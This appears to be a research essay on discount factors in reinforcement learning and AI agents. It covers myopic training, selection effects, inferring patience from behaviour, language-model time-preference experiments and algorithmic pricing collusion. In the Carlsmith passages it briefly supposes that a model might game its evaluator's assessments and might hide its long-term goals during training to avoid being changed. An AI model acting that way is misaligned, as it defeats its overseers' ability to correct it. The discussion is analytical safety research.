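Myopic training reinforces each action only by its immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0, but it can still produce a far-sighted policy. Suppose the designer uses Q*(s, a) as the immediate reward, where Q*(s, a) is the true value that Q-learning tries to estimate, calculated from the original rewards with a discount factor such as 0.9. The best policy at γ = 0 then picks the action with the highest Q* in every state, as does the best policy for the original rewards at γ = 0.9.

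The bus-engine problem shows the difference this makes.

| Mileage and action | Original reward | Q* at a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | 1 | 5.34 |
| Low, replace | −0.5 | 4.31 |
| High, keep | 0.2 | 4.08 |
| High, replace | −0.5 | 4.31 |

A program trained at γ = 0 on the original rewards learns never to replace an engine. If the rewards are replaced with the values in the last column, it learns to replace high-mileage engines, even though γ is still 0.

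The construction also works in reverse. Start with any immediate reward M(s, a) for training at γ = 0, choose any other discount factor γ, and define a new reward that also depends on the next state s′:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

Adding $\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$ to this reward gives M(s, a), so M satisfies the equation for the optimal values under R. The policy that always picks the action with the highest M is therefore the best policy for R at the chosen γ. If M is the original bus rewards and γ is 0.9, keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.02, and replacing it earns −0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.4. A program trained at 0.9 on these new rewards learns never to replace an engine, as does the program trained at 0 on the original rewards.

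*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that for any reward function and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, there is another reward function that has the same optimal policies and optimal values at the second discount factor as the original has at the first. A developer therefore can't predict from γ alone how far-sighted a policy will be, because that also depends on the reward.

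This equivalence is exact, but it assumes that someone can compute Q*, and a designer who could do that for a hard problem would have little need to train a program. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the long-run value of each action. Carlsmith's example is a developer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over the next year. There isn't time for many year-long training attempts, so the developer rewards actions that seem likely to lead to profit. The incentivized episode stays short because the updates depend on a prediction about next year rather than on next year's events.

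Carlsmith points out that the model may then learn to aim for the evaluator's short-term assessment instead of profit. An evaluator's predictions are also noisier than actual results, so they distinguish less well between long-term goals. A developer might see that a model's plans will help the company for three years but miss the harm they would do to others.

The trained program also doesn't have to reason about the future to score well on such rewards. It might estimate long-run consequences each time it acts, or it might have learned which actions evaluators rate highly. Myopic training with far-sighted approval, as in the MONA method, is nevertheless one proposal for making AI systems safer, though researchers dispute its benefits.

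### Selection outside the training algorithm

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the best-known experiment on myopic training. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma so that a program plays against its past self, with the reward at each step depending on its current action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
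|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the program did last time, defecting raises its reward by 0.5 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. An agent should therefore cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5. Over many steps, constant cooperation averages 0 per step and constant defection averages −0.5. The program can't observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting.

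Krueger and colleagues trained the program with γ = 0, which should make it defect, so they counted cooperation as a failure to make it myopic. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the program almost always learned to defect, as expected with γ = 0.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had γ = 0, and its score was its reward on the last step of the interval. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals.

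One explanation is that the outer selection works over a longer period than the updates. A learner that cooperates throughout an interval receives 0 on the last step, while one that defects throughout receives −0.5, so the selection step tends to copy the cooperator. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, which is consistent with this explanation.

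But population-based training led to some cooperation even with T = 1, when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it can also favor cooperation because cooperation correlates with reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards, although their present cooperation didn't cause those rewards.

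To test whether correlation alone could have this effect, they tried Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer selection. The program estimated each action's value as the average reward it had received for that action. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate but sometimes chose at random. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the program would defect.

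In 10 of 30 runs, the program instead cooperated most of the time. Its previous and present actions were usually the same, so a long spell of defecting mostly earned rewards of −0.5, which lowered the estimate for defecting until the program went back to cooperating. Both estimates stayed near −0.07 in these runs, and persistent cooperation still appeared in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

This result is fragile because it depends on how the program started. The program was given an artificial memory of having defected and received −0.5, and a first state in which it had supposedly just cooperated. Without that kind of starting point, it always learned to defect. In the cooperating runs, a myopic update rule settled into behaviour that looks patient, but that is no reason to expect the same in ordinary Q-learning. An observer who fitted a discount factor to those runs would get a value near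 or above 0.5, even though the program's estimates included no reward beyond the present step.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners through several copies of the environment so that one learner's cooperation benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation to close to the level without outer selection, though with ten learners and T = 1 it still occurred up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

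The effect also appeared in a prediction task, where learners could make one target easier to predict later by giving a worse prediction of another now. Learners often did this under population-based training, but not under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases users' interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see become less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Because these effects on users were built into the simulation, it can't show how strong they are on a real platform. Context swapping didn't reduce the changes in users, perhaps because the user populations in the different copies diverged and needed different recommendations.

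In the cases with an outer layer of selection, the policies match what the training as a whole selected for rather than γ. Population-based training extended the incentivized episode beyond one step, even though the learners' own update rule ignored everything after the first step. Researchers apply a weaker form of the same selection when they train several versions of a program and keep the one that scores best over a long evaluation. Training can therefore reward patience even when the code sets γ = 0.

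### Generalisation beyond the rewarded span

A program may also become far-sighted even if training never rewards it for that. Carlsmith imagines a model that learns to collect gold coins during each episode. Its goal might be to get coins in that episode, or to get as many as possible over all time. Carlsmith notes that the two goals can perform equally well while the model doesn't know that other episodes exist, or rarely has a chance to give up coins now for more later. The same is true of the different rules for waiting in the threshold example.

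One reason to expect the longer goal, he argues, is that goals may not come with a time limit unless something adds one. "Solve this maths problem" is a natural goal for a model to learn from five-minute problems, and nothing in it implies that the solution stops mattering after five minutes. A model may also measure time in moves, tokens or clicks. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks, that limit doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time.

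The main reason to doubt that a model will learn goals extending beyond the episode is that training penalises such goals whenever they reduce reward within the episode. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The model would lose the reward for solving the problem, and the updates would discourage whatever led to the letter. Carlsmith also suspects that month-long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely than five-minute ones do, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences. He describes part of this intuition as hazy.

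Abilities can generalise to longer horizons. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers and Ji (2025) study policies that learn to reach nearby goals and are then given distant ones. They connect success with planning invariance, which means that a policy heading for a goal takes the same action as it would if it were heading for a waypoint along the route. A robot with this property that can cross one room can cross a building, because each part of the journey resembles something it has already learned. Myers and Ji prove that policies can generalise in this way under some assumptions.

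A program can be able to pursue a distant goal without preferring it to a nearer one. The robot may cross the building when its operator sets that goal, and still have no consistent way to choose between a small reward nearby and a large one at the far end. So this work makes it more plausible that short training can produce a program that acts effectively over long periods, but it isn't evidence about the program's δ. The gold-coin case concerns what a program aims at, but it is a thought experiment. Generalisation therefore has the weakest direct evidence of the three ways of departing from γ, although it is the only one in which the training as a whole gives no incentive for patience.

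### Training that covers many delays

In the threshold example, the program can easily depart from γ because its training includes only one delay. Suppose instead that the reward of 2 can arrive after any number of steps from 1 to 20, and that the program learns the best choice for each delay at γ = 0.8. Rather than take 1 now, it will wait three steps, since 2 × 0.8³ is 1.02, but not four, since 2 × 0.8⁴ is 0.82. Only a discount factor between 0.794 and 0.841 fits both choices. If the amounts vary as well, the program will also learn to wait one step for 1.26 but not for 1.24, which narrows the range to between 0.794 and 0.806.

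If training covers enough amounts and delays, a program trained to optimality must act like an agent with a δ of 0.8 in the choices it was trained on. On the as-if reading of δ, a discount factor only summarises choices, so this is enough for the program to have that δ. A network that has learned hundreds of these trade-offs may well extend the pattern to a delay of 25 steps, since a constant discount is a simpler rule than a list of separate cases.

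Some methods also preserve more of γ than the choices alone do. In the original three-step task, Q-learning gives waiting an estimated value of 1.02 when γ is 0.8 and 1.94 when γ is 0.99, even though the resulting choices are the same. This qualifies the premise that updates favour neither policy, because the updates also depend on the stored estimates. If the training included delays of one and two steps as well, a network could learn how the estimates fall with delay and extrapolate to longer delays. It would then value waiting ten steps at 0.21 if trained with 0.8 and 1.81 if trained with 0.99, and its choices would match those implied by γ. A program that plans while it runs, by adding up discounted rewards before each move, applies γ directly in every new situation.

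Carlsmith proposes using the same fact as a safeguard. Developers can offer the gold-coin model a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, and train it to take the earlier ones. He expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wanted coins over all time might turn down the later coins to avoid being changed.

This objection makes inheritance a reasonable first guess for a program that has learned many trade-offs and faces new ones of the same kind. But the objection assumes that training reaches the optimal policy, and real training stops short of that. At γ = 0.8, waiting three steps is only 2.4% better than taking the reward of 1, so small errors in the estimates could reverse the choice. Denis similarly points out that when a large reward is a long walk away, the short-sighted policy can have a value very close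 to the best, even with a suitable γ.

The objection also assumes that the new choices use the same units of time as the training environment. A γ of 0.8 per step determines the weight of a reward 25 steps away in that environment, but not the weight of a payment due in six months. With a δ of 0.8, the payment keeps 26% of its weight if the program treats a month as one step, and almost none if it treats a day as one step. If training never connected steps with dates, it gives no reason to prefer either figure.

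The claim that a trained policy need not inherit its discount is much weaker than the claim that it does not. The weaker claim requires only one policy that fits the training and departs from γ in other situations, and such policies are easy to construct. Showing that a particular program does not inherit its γ requires evidence from that program's behaviour. The myopic learners that defected under plain REINFORCE did what their γ implied, and programs trained on many delays may often do so too.

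A brand may pay an AI agent for the results of its marketing. The discount factor used in training, γ, is useful evidence about the agent's own discount factor, δ, if the training included choices between earlier and later sales over periods similar to those in its work for the brand. If the agent learned only from quick reactions to single advertisements, training with γ set to 0.99 or to 0 could have produced the same agent. The brand would learn more about δ by offering the agent several payment dates and seeing how its work changes.

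## Inferring a discount factor from behaviour, in people and in language models

A brand that offers its AI agent several payment dates and observes how its choices change is trying to estimate the agent's revealed discount, which is the discount factor, if there is one, that best fits those choices. Economists have tried to estimate discount factors in people for decades. Both estimates are difficult because a choice between now and later depends on how much the person or agent values each payoff as well as on their patience, and an observer sees only the choice.

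### One policy, many discount factors

In the bus-engine problem, a manager with a δ of 0.9 keeps low-mileage engines and replaces high-mileage ones. An outsider who sees her do this but doesn't know what running an old engine is worth to her can't tell how patient she is. She may be patient, and replace an engine that still earns 0.2 because a new one will earn more later. Or she may care only about the current period, and replace old engines because they break down and lose her money now.

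We can make the two managers match exactly. With the original rewards and a δ of 0.9, keeping a low-mileage engine is worth 1.034 more to her than replacing it, and replacing a high-mileage engine is worth 0.231 more than keeping it. For any other δ, we leave the cost of replacement at 0.5 and look for rewards from keeping an engine that produce the same two differences.

Let $V_L$ and $V_H$ be the values of having a low-mileage and a high-mileage engine. Replacement always leads to a low-mileage engine, so it is worth $-0.5+\delta V_L$. Keeping a low-mileage engine has to be worth 1.034 more than that, which gives $V_L=0.534/(1-\delta)$, and $V_H$ is the value of replacement. The reward from keeping an engine is whatever remains of its value after subtracting the discounted future:

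$$r_L=0.534+0.517\,\delta,\qquad r_H=-0.731+1.034\,\delta .$$

| Manager's δ | Reward from keeping a low-mileage engine | Reward from keeping a high-mileage engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.29 |

All four managers follow the same policy, and each would pay the same amount to avoid the opposite choice. Economists usually assume that random influences make a manager occasionally depart from her best action, more often when little depends on the choice. They can infer from the frequency of these departures how strongly she prefers one action to the other. They still can't infer δ, because the same construction works, with slightly different numbers, when the model includes the random influences.

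The managers stop acting alike if the cost of replacement rises permanently from 0.5 to 0.8. The manager with a δ of 0 stops replacing engines, since keeping an old one loses her only 0.73, while the manager with a δ of 0.9 goes on replacing them. An employer who had guessed the wrong δ would therefore mispredict the new behaviour, even though the guess had fit the old behaviour perfectly.

### The restriction that economists add

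John Rust showed in 1994 that the problem is general. Unless an economist restricts the payoffs in a model of this kind, the data can't identify δ, because different discount factors can fit the data equally well with suitable payoffs. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 how much the economist has to assume. Given δ, the distribution of the random influences and the payoffs from one reference action, the observed choices determine all the other payoffs. In the table, replacement is the reference action, and each δ gives a different pair of rewards.

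To estimate δ as well, the economist needs something that changes the future but not today's payoffs, which is called an exclusion restriction. Suppose the manager learns that an inspector will come next period, once only, and charge her 1 for each engine that has high mileage by then. Her rewards today don't change, but keeping an old engine now leads to a fine of 1 next period, which counts as δ today. Her preference for replacing it therefore rises from 0.23 to 0.23 + δ. If it rises to 1.13, her δ is 0.9, and if it stays at 0.23, her δ is 0.

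Magnac and Thesmar proposed one restriction that identifies δ. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord objected in 2020 that it is hard to interpret, because it applies to a quantity that mixes today's payoff with expected later ones. Their own restriction applies to payoffs directly, and requires two situations in which an action has the same payoff today but different expected later payoffs. Even then, several values of δ may fit the data, because the economist has to use δ to value those later payoffs, so it appears in the equation many times.

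The restriction is an assumption about payoffs, and we can't confirm it from the choices alone. If news of the inspection also embarrasses the manager today, part of her reaction doesn't reflect her patience.

### Inferring rewards when the discount is wrong

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour the rewards that would explain it. Most of this work assumes that the agent discounts exponentially, by the same factor for every period. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines agents that discount in other ways, including hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience.

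Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. She can also go home at either of the first two steps, for a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

at the start, so joining and exercising looks better than staying away. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

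What she does depends on how she handles the conflict. Skalse and Abate would call her resolute if she keeps to her original plan, naive if she joins and then goes home, and sophisticated if she foresees that she would go home and so never joins.

An observer who knows the rewards might look for a constant discount factor that fits each agent's policy. Any factor above about 0.59 fits the resolute agent's policy. Any factor below about 0.53 fits the sophisticated agent's policy, which includes going home if it were ever at the gym. No factor fits the naive agent's policy, because buying a membership and not using it loses 1 at every discount factor. The observer would therefore call the resolute agent patient, the sophisticated agent impatient and the naive agent irrational, even though all three have the same discount function.

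An inverse reinforcement learning program would usually fix the discount factor and infer the rewards. It could then explain the naive agent's behaviour only by inferring a false reward, such as one for buying memberships. Knowing how the agent discounts doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, even unlimited observation of its behaviour reveals too little about its rewards to identify the best policy for those rewards.

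### A range of discount factors from known rewards

An observer who knows the rewards can instead infer the discount factor from the agent's behaviour. In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi assume that the agent discounts exponentially and that the observer knows its complete policy, the rewards and the transition probabilities. Their algorithm returns every discount factor for which the policy is optimal.

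In the simplest case, an agent chooses between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 in every later period. Waiting is worth γ/(1−γ) to an agent with discount factor γ, so an observer who sees the agent wait can conclude only that γ is at least 1/2.

With more states, the algorithm uses Richard Smallwood's result that the optimal policy changes at only finitely many discount factors, and in only one state at each. The algorithm therefore compares the observed policy with every policy that differs from it in a single state. For each, it solves a polynomial equation to find the discount factors at which the two policies are equally good. These discount factors divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and the algorithm tests whether the observed policy is optimal at the midpoint of each. The answer can consist of two separate intervals, because a policy can stop being optimal as the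 discount factor rises and later become optimal again.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues give an example with four states and two actions, in which the optimal policy changes at discount factors of 0.38 and 0.91. An agent that takes the larger immediate reward in every state must have a discount factor of at most 0.38. An agent that takes the second action in every state, even though its immediate reward is smaller in two of them, must have a discount factor of at least 0.91.

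These ranges assume that the agent's policy is exactly optimal. When Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues let the policy that takes the second action everywhere fall short of the optimum by up to 0.1 on their measure, its range grows from 0.91–1 to 0.09–1. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so a realistic range for a trained program may rule out very few discount factors.

A trained program is still easier to study than a person in some respects, because its designer wrote the rewards down and an observer can put copies of it in any state and record what they do. But the inferred discount factor depends on which rewards the observer uses. The bus program from the previous section learned to replace old engines at γ = 0 because its training rewards already included the future effects of its actions. Its policy implies a discount factor of at least 0.61 under the original rewards, but is optimal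 at every discount factor from 0 up to 1 under the rewards it trained on.

### Language models' answers about money

Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with several kinds of reward, none of which sets a value for $100 received next year. Researchers have therefore used the economists' survey method and asked models to choose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones.

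*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave language models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the delay has a weight of 0.5. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the weights for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

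A model that follows a hyperbola has no single δ. With k = 0.1 per month, the first month of delay multiplies a payoff's weight by 0.91, and the sixtieth multiplies it by 0.99. *Utility Engineering* infers from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but that weight also depends on k. At k = 0.1, a payoff five years away keeps 14% of its weight, while at k = 1 it keeps less than 2%. The main analysis left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so it can't show how common consistent discounting is.

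Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices. Each choice was between an amount in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list, and 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait. The discount factors calculated from the answers could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

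This test can't distinguish between patient agents. The amounts suggest that these are discount factors for the three extra weeks. A factor of 0.95 per three weeks compounds to about 0.41 per year, so anyone with an annual δ between 0.41 and 1 would switch at the second question and get the same score. The scores are more useful for comparing one model's answers under different instructions, which was the main aim.

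Mazyaki and colleagues told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how far its discount factor moved. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both of which reason before they answer, came near the largest possible change of 0.33. These two also favoured later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a disaster. GPT-4o's discount factor tended to move in the wrong direction. Two other models gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare them to random number generators.

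### Choices without the expected structure

Any agent that discounts the future, exponentially or hyperbolically, should want a larger premium for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small and mid-size open models, using sums below $100 and delays of up to 180 days. Most of the models did not show this pattern in their choices.

With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was even indifferent at a smaller premium when the delay was longer. A person with this pattern might regard $100 now as equal to $130 in 30 days, and also as equal to $110 in 180 days. A future dollar would then be worth 77 cents now if it came in 30 days and 91 cents if it came in 180, so she would value the later dollar more. One can fit a discount factor to such answers, but it would not describe them.

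Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required higher premiums for longer delays, but turning its reasoning mode on or off changed the size of those premiums. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent with the standard axioms of rational choice. So coherent choices between gambles don't guarantee a consistent treatment of delay.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-question survey to test a later version of Qwen3-4B that has no reasoning mode. It reports values of k below 0.005 for the model, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is per day, as is usual for this survey, a payment 100 days away keeps at least 67% of its weight for the model and about 43% for a person. Asking for written reasoning made the 4B model more present-biased and an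 8B model more patient.

They then gave the model an investment problem with a deadline. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid $100,000 or more in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay in time. The model still chose the ten-year option in 47–53% of cases. Its choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the options, so the near-even split didn't reflect indecision. The size of the reward made almost no difference.

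Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran the deadline problem on 30 models. Only commercial frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option that could pay in time in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. The problem tests competence at using a deadline more than patience. But if a model fails it, there is little reason to trust a discount factor calculated from the model's other answers. The strongest models may not share the small models' failures.

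### Changing the answers from inside the model

Mráz and Shenk (2026) looked for the source of these choices in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, they recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B on short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions, such as what to consider when planning a project. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and took the difference between the two averages, which gives a direction in the space of activations. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it answered new questions.

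In the new questions, a user is offered one sum now or another after a delay and asks which to take. The delays ran from an hour to ten years. Without intervention, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, on average, for the model to be indifferent. Pushing the activations towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and pushing them towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. At a delay of ten years, the two settings differed by a factor of more than 56. Pushing them by the same amount in random directions had smaller effects with no consistent sign.

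The strongest interventions were large compared with the model's normal activations. Mráz and Shenk also acknowledge that the direction may represent more than time, because long-term answers tend to be more abstract and short-term ones more urgent. Even so, a direction found with questions about planning changed answers about money, which would be surprising if those answers depended only on the wording of each question.

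Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted choices in the smaller Qwen model this way. A simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy from one layer of the network. Yet the same model ignored the deadline in about half of the investment problems, so a network can represent time clearly without consistently using it to make choices.

### Preference, imitation or prompt

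A model's answers might express a preference about time, imitate the answers people give, or follow from incidental features of the prompt. Such features explain much of the evidence from smaller models. The order of two options shouldn't matter to an agent with a discount factor, and neither should a request to write out its reasoning, unless the reasoning corrects a mistake. The prompt explains less about GPT-4o's smooth curve, because *Utility Engineering* averaged over both orders of the options. But GPT-4o also gave scattered answers in the eight-question test, so its smooth curve may hold only for one kind of question.

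Imitation would explain that curve well. Economists have published hyperbolic results for decades, and a larger model should reproduce the patterns in its training text more accurately. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked models to explain their answers, several described simulating a typical human. DeepSeek's model referred to research on hyperbolic discounting and gave a different switching point when asked again. These explanations are weak evidence, since a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. The response to the finance-minister prompt is better evidence, because it shows that the choices depend on the character the model is told to play.

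The low values of k are evidence against the models simply copying the average survey respondent, which should produce a k near 0.013. They might instead be copying financial advice, which tends to recommend waiting, or calculating a return and comparing it with market interest rates. If a bank pays 5%, anyone who can borrow and save at that rate should accept a 20% premium for waiting a year, however impatient they are. Economists have the same difficulty interpreting people's answers, as the wide range of human estimates showed.

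On the as-if reading of δ, a discount factor can be both imitated and a preference. A model that always chose as a typical person would, in surveys and in its work, would have that person's revealed discount factor, regardless of its origin. But an imitated discount factor can change with the character being imitated, so an estimate made under one prompt may not hold under another. For the models in these studies, the evidence supports prompt effects and imitation better than a preference that the model keeps across settings. The steering experiments show that intervening inside a model can shift its choices in a consistent direction, but not that the model has a stable discount factor without intervention.

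### Evidence for a stable discount

If a language model has a stable discount factor, rewording a choice without changing its substance should not change the estimate. An experimenter could swap the order of the options, replace "in 365 days" with "in a year", and ask the model to choose for itself or to advise a user. The advice should be analysed separately, because an adviser may properly recommend what suits the client. Models shouldn't be held to a higher standard than people could meet, and people's measured discount factors correlated at only about 0.4 from one year to the next.

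The estimate should also stay the same across small and large sums, or at least change regularly with the amount. People tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so a similar pattern in a model wouldn't rule out a preference. Mráz and Shenk varied the immediate sum from $30 to $800 at each ratio of later to sooner money, but combined the results into one average. The same design could show whether the model's indifference point depends on the amount.

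The most demanding test would use work with real consequences over many steps. Suppose an AI agent runs a simulated shop, and once a day it can spend $10 on an improvement that adds $1 to profit on every later day. With d days left, the improvement is worth $\delta+\delta^2+\cdots+\delta^d$ dollars to an agent with a daily discount factor of δ. The agent should stop buying when this value falls below 10.

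| Daily δ | Fewest days left at which the improvement is worth $10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.92 | 25 |
| 0.9 | Never |

An experimenter can change the announced length of the simulation without changing the day's prices, which is the kind of restriction that identifies δ in people. An agent that stops buying when fewer than 15 days remain behaves as if its δ were about 0.95, but it might instead have learned a fixed rule to stop investing two weeks before anything ends. Raising the price to $15 would distinguish the two. An agent with a δ of 0.95 should then stop when fewer than 31 days remain, while an agent following the fixed rule would still stop two weeks before the end.

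The instructions matter here too. An agent told to maximise the final balance should act as if δ were 1, and its success would show that it follows instructions and calculates well. A brand that wants to write a contract should therefore run the test under the instructions the agent will have at work, and check whether a δ estimated from some choices predicts the rest.

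## How the discount factor was read in studies of pricing algorithms

Economists who study pricing algorithms choose the discount factor themselves, whereas a brand that tests an AI agent tries to infer it from the agent's choices. The economists write a discount factor into programs that set prices, let the programs compete, and see whether prices end up above the competitive level. They tend to interpret the discount factor as the sellers' patience, because economic theory explains cartels by their members' patience.

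### When patient firms can sustain a cartel

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs 2 to make, and customers buy one unit per period from the cheaper firm at any price up to 10. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' combined profit, is 10. If both charge it, they split the sale and each earns 4. If one firm charges slightly less, it makes the whole sale and earns almost 8. The other can threaten to respond by pricing close to cost forever, which would leave both with profits of about 0. Economists call this threat a grim trigger.

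Let $\pi_C$ be a firm's profit per period in the cartel, $\pi_N$ its profit under competition, and $\pi_D$ its profit in the one period when it undercuts. Staying in the cartel is at least as good as undercutting if

$$\frac{\pi_C}{1-\delta}\geq \pi_D+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\pi_N .$$

Multiplying by 1−δ and rearranging gives

$$\delta\geq\frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}.$$

In the example, the threshold is (8 − 4)/(8 − 0), or 0.5. If n firms share the sale, each earns 8/n in the cartel and the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so four firms need a δ of at least 0.75. As in a relational contract, each firm gives up a gain today to protect its share of future profits.

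Folk theorems generalise this reasoning. They show that if players are patient enough, threats can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, cite a version that holds even if players remember only the previous period. But folk theorems describe what patient firms can sustain, without predicting that they will. Charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium at every δ, meaning that no firm could gain by changing its own plan.

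### Two Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would learn to keep prices high without being told to. In their main experiment, two Q-learning sellers each choose one of 15 prices every period, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so a seller can respond to a price cut. The sellers choose at random at first and do so less often over time. A session ends once neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods, which takes about 850,000 periods at mid-range settings.

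The two products differ slightly, so a seller that undercuts doesn't take every customer. With the demand and costs in the experiment, a seller earns about 0.223 per period under competition, 0.337 when both charge the monopoly price, and 0.412 in a single period if it makes the most profitable price cut. The grim-trigger threshold is therefore about 0.39, consistent with the figure of about 0.4 that Calvano and colleagues give.

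The researchers set the discount factor at 0.95. They write it as δ, which represents patience in the theory, and call sellers with a value of 0 short-sighted. But in the code it affects the sellers' behaviour only through the Q-learning updates and the starting estimates, so it is a training discount, γ.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. They calculated the gain from average profit per period after prices settled, so the discount factor used for evaluation was in effect 1.

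To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period and then let both learned policies respond. The other seller cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit, on average by 3–4%. When the forced cut was small, both sellers went even lower in the next period before returning to their old prices. This further drop makes sense as a punishment, but wouldn't happen if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

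The sellers never learned a grim trigger strategy. During training, a random price change would have set it off and kept both sellers at low prices until further experiments moved them off those prices. Milder punishments let them return to high prices.

These punishments would deter many owners whose δ is well below a γ of 0.95. When both sellers charge 1.78, a common outcome, each earns about 0.323 per period. If one cheats by cutting its price to 1.58, it earns 0.355 for one period. In the next period the rival charges about 1.54 and the cheater 1.55, and the cheater earns 0.249. The cheater therefore gains 0.032 and then loses 0.074 in the first period of punishment. That loss makes the cut unprofitable for any owner with a δ above 0.032/0.074, or about 0.43, and the later periods of punishment lower this threshold further.

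### Lowering the discount factor

When Calvano and colleagues lowered γ, the profit gain fell smoothly from over 80% to 16% at γ = 0.35. Cartel theory predicts roughly this decline as firms become less patient, although the gain started to fall well before γ reached the grim-trigger threshold. Much of the remaining 16% may come from the price grid, because rounding the competitive price up to the next available price alone would produce a gain of close to 12%.

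When the discount factor fell below 0.35, the gain rose again. The increase was small, but it contradicts the theory, which predicts that less patient firms collude less because they have less reason to fear punishment. At γ = 0, collusion can't be an equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that γ also changes how fast the sellers learn. Suppose prices have settled and a seller earns π in every period. With a learning rate of α, each update changes its estimate Q for the current price to

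$$(1-\alpha)Q+\alpha(\pi+\gamma Q)=\bigl[1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\bigr]Q+\alpha\pi .$$

The old estimate keeps a relative weight of 1 − α(1−γ), and the newest reward gets the remaining α(1−γ). The table uses this experiment's learning rate, α = 0.15.

| γ | Weight of the newest reward | Updates needed to absorb half of a lasting change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0075 | About 92 |
| 0.35 | 0.0975 | About 7 |
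| 0 | 0.15 | About 4 |

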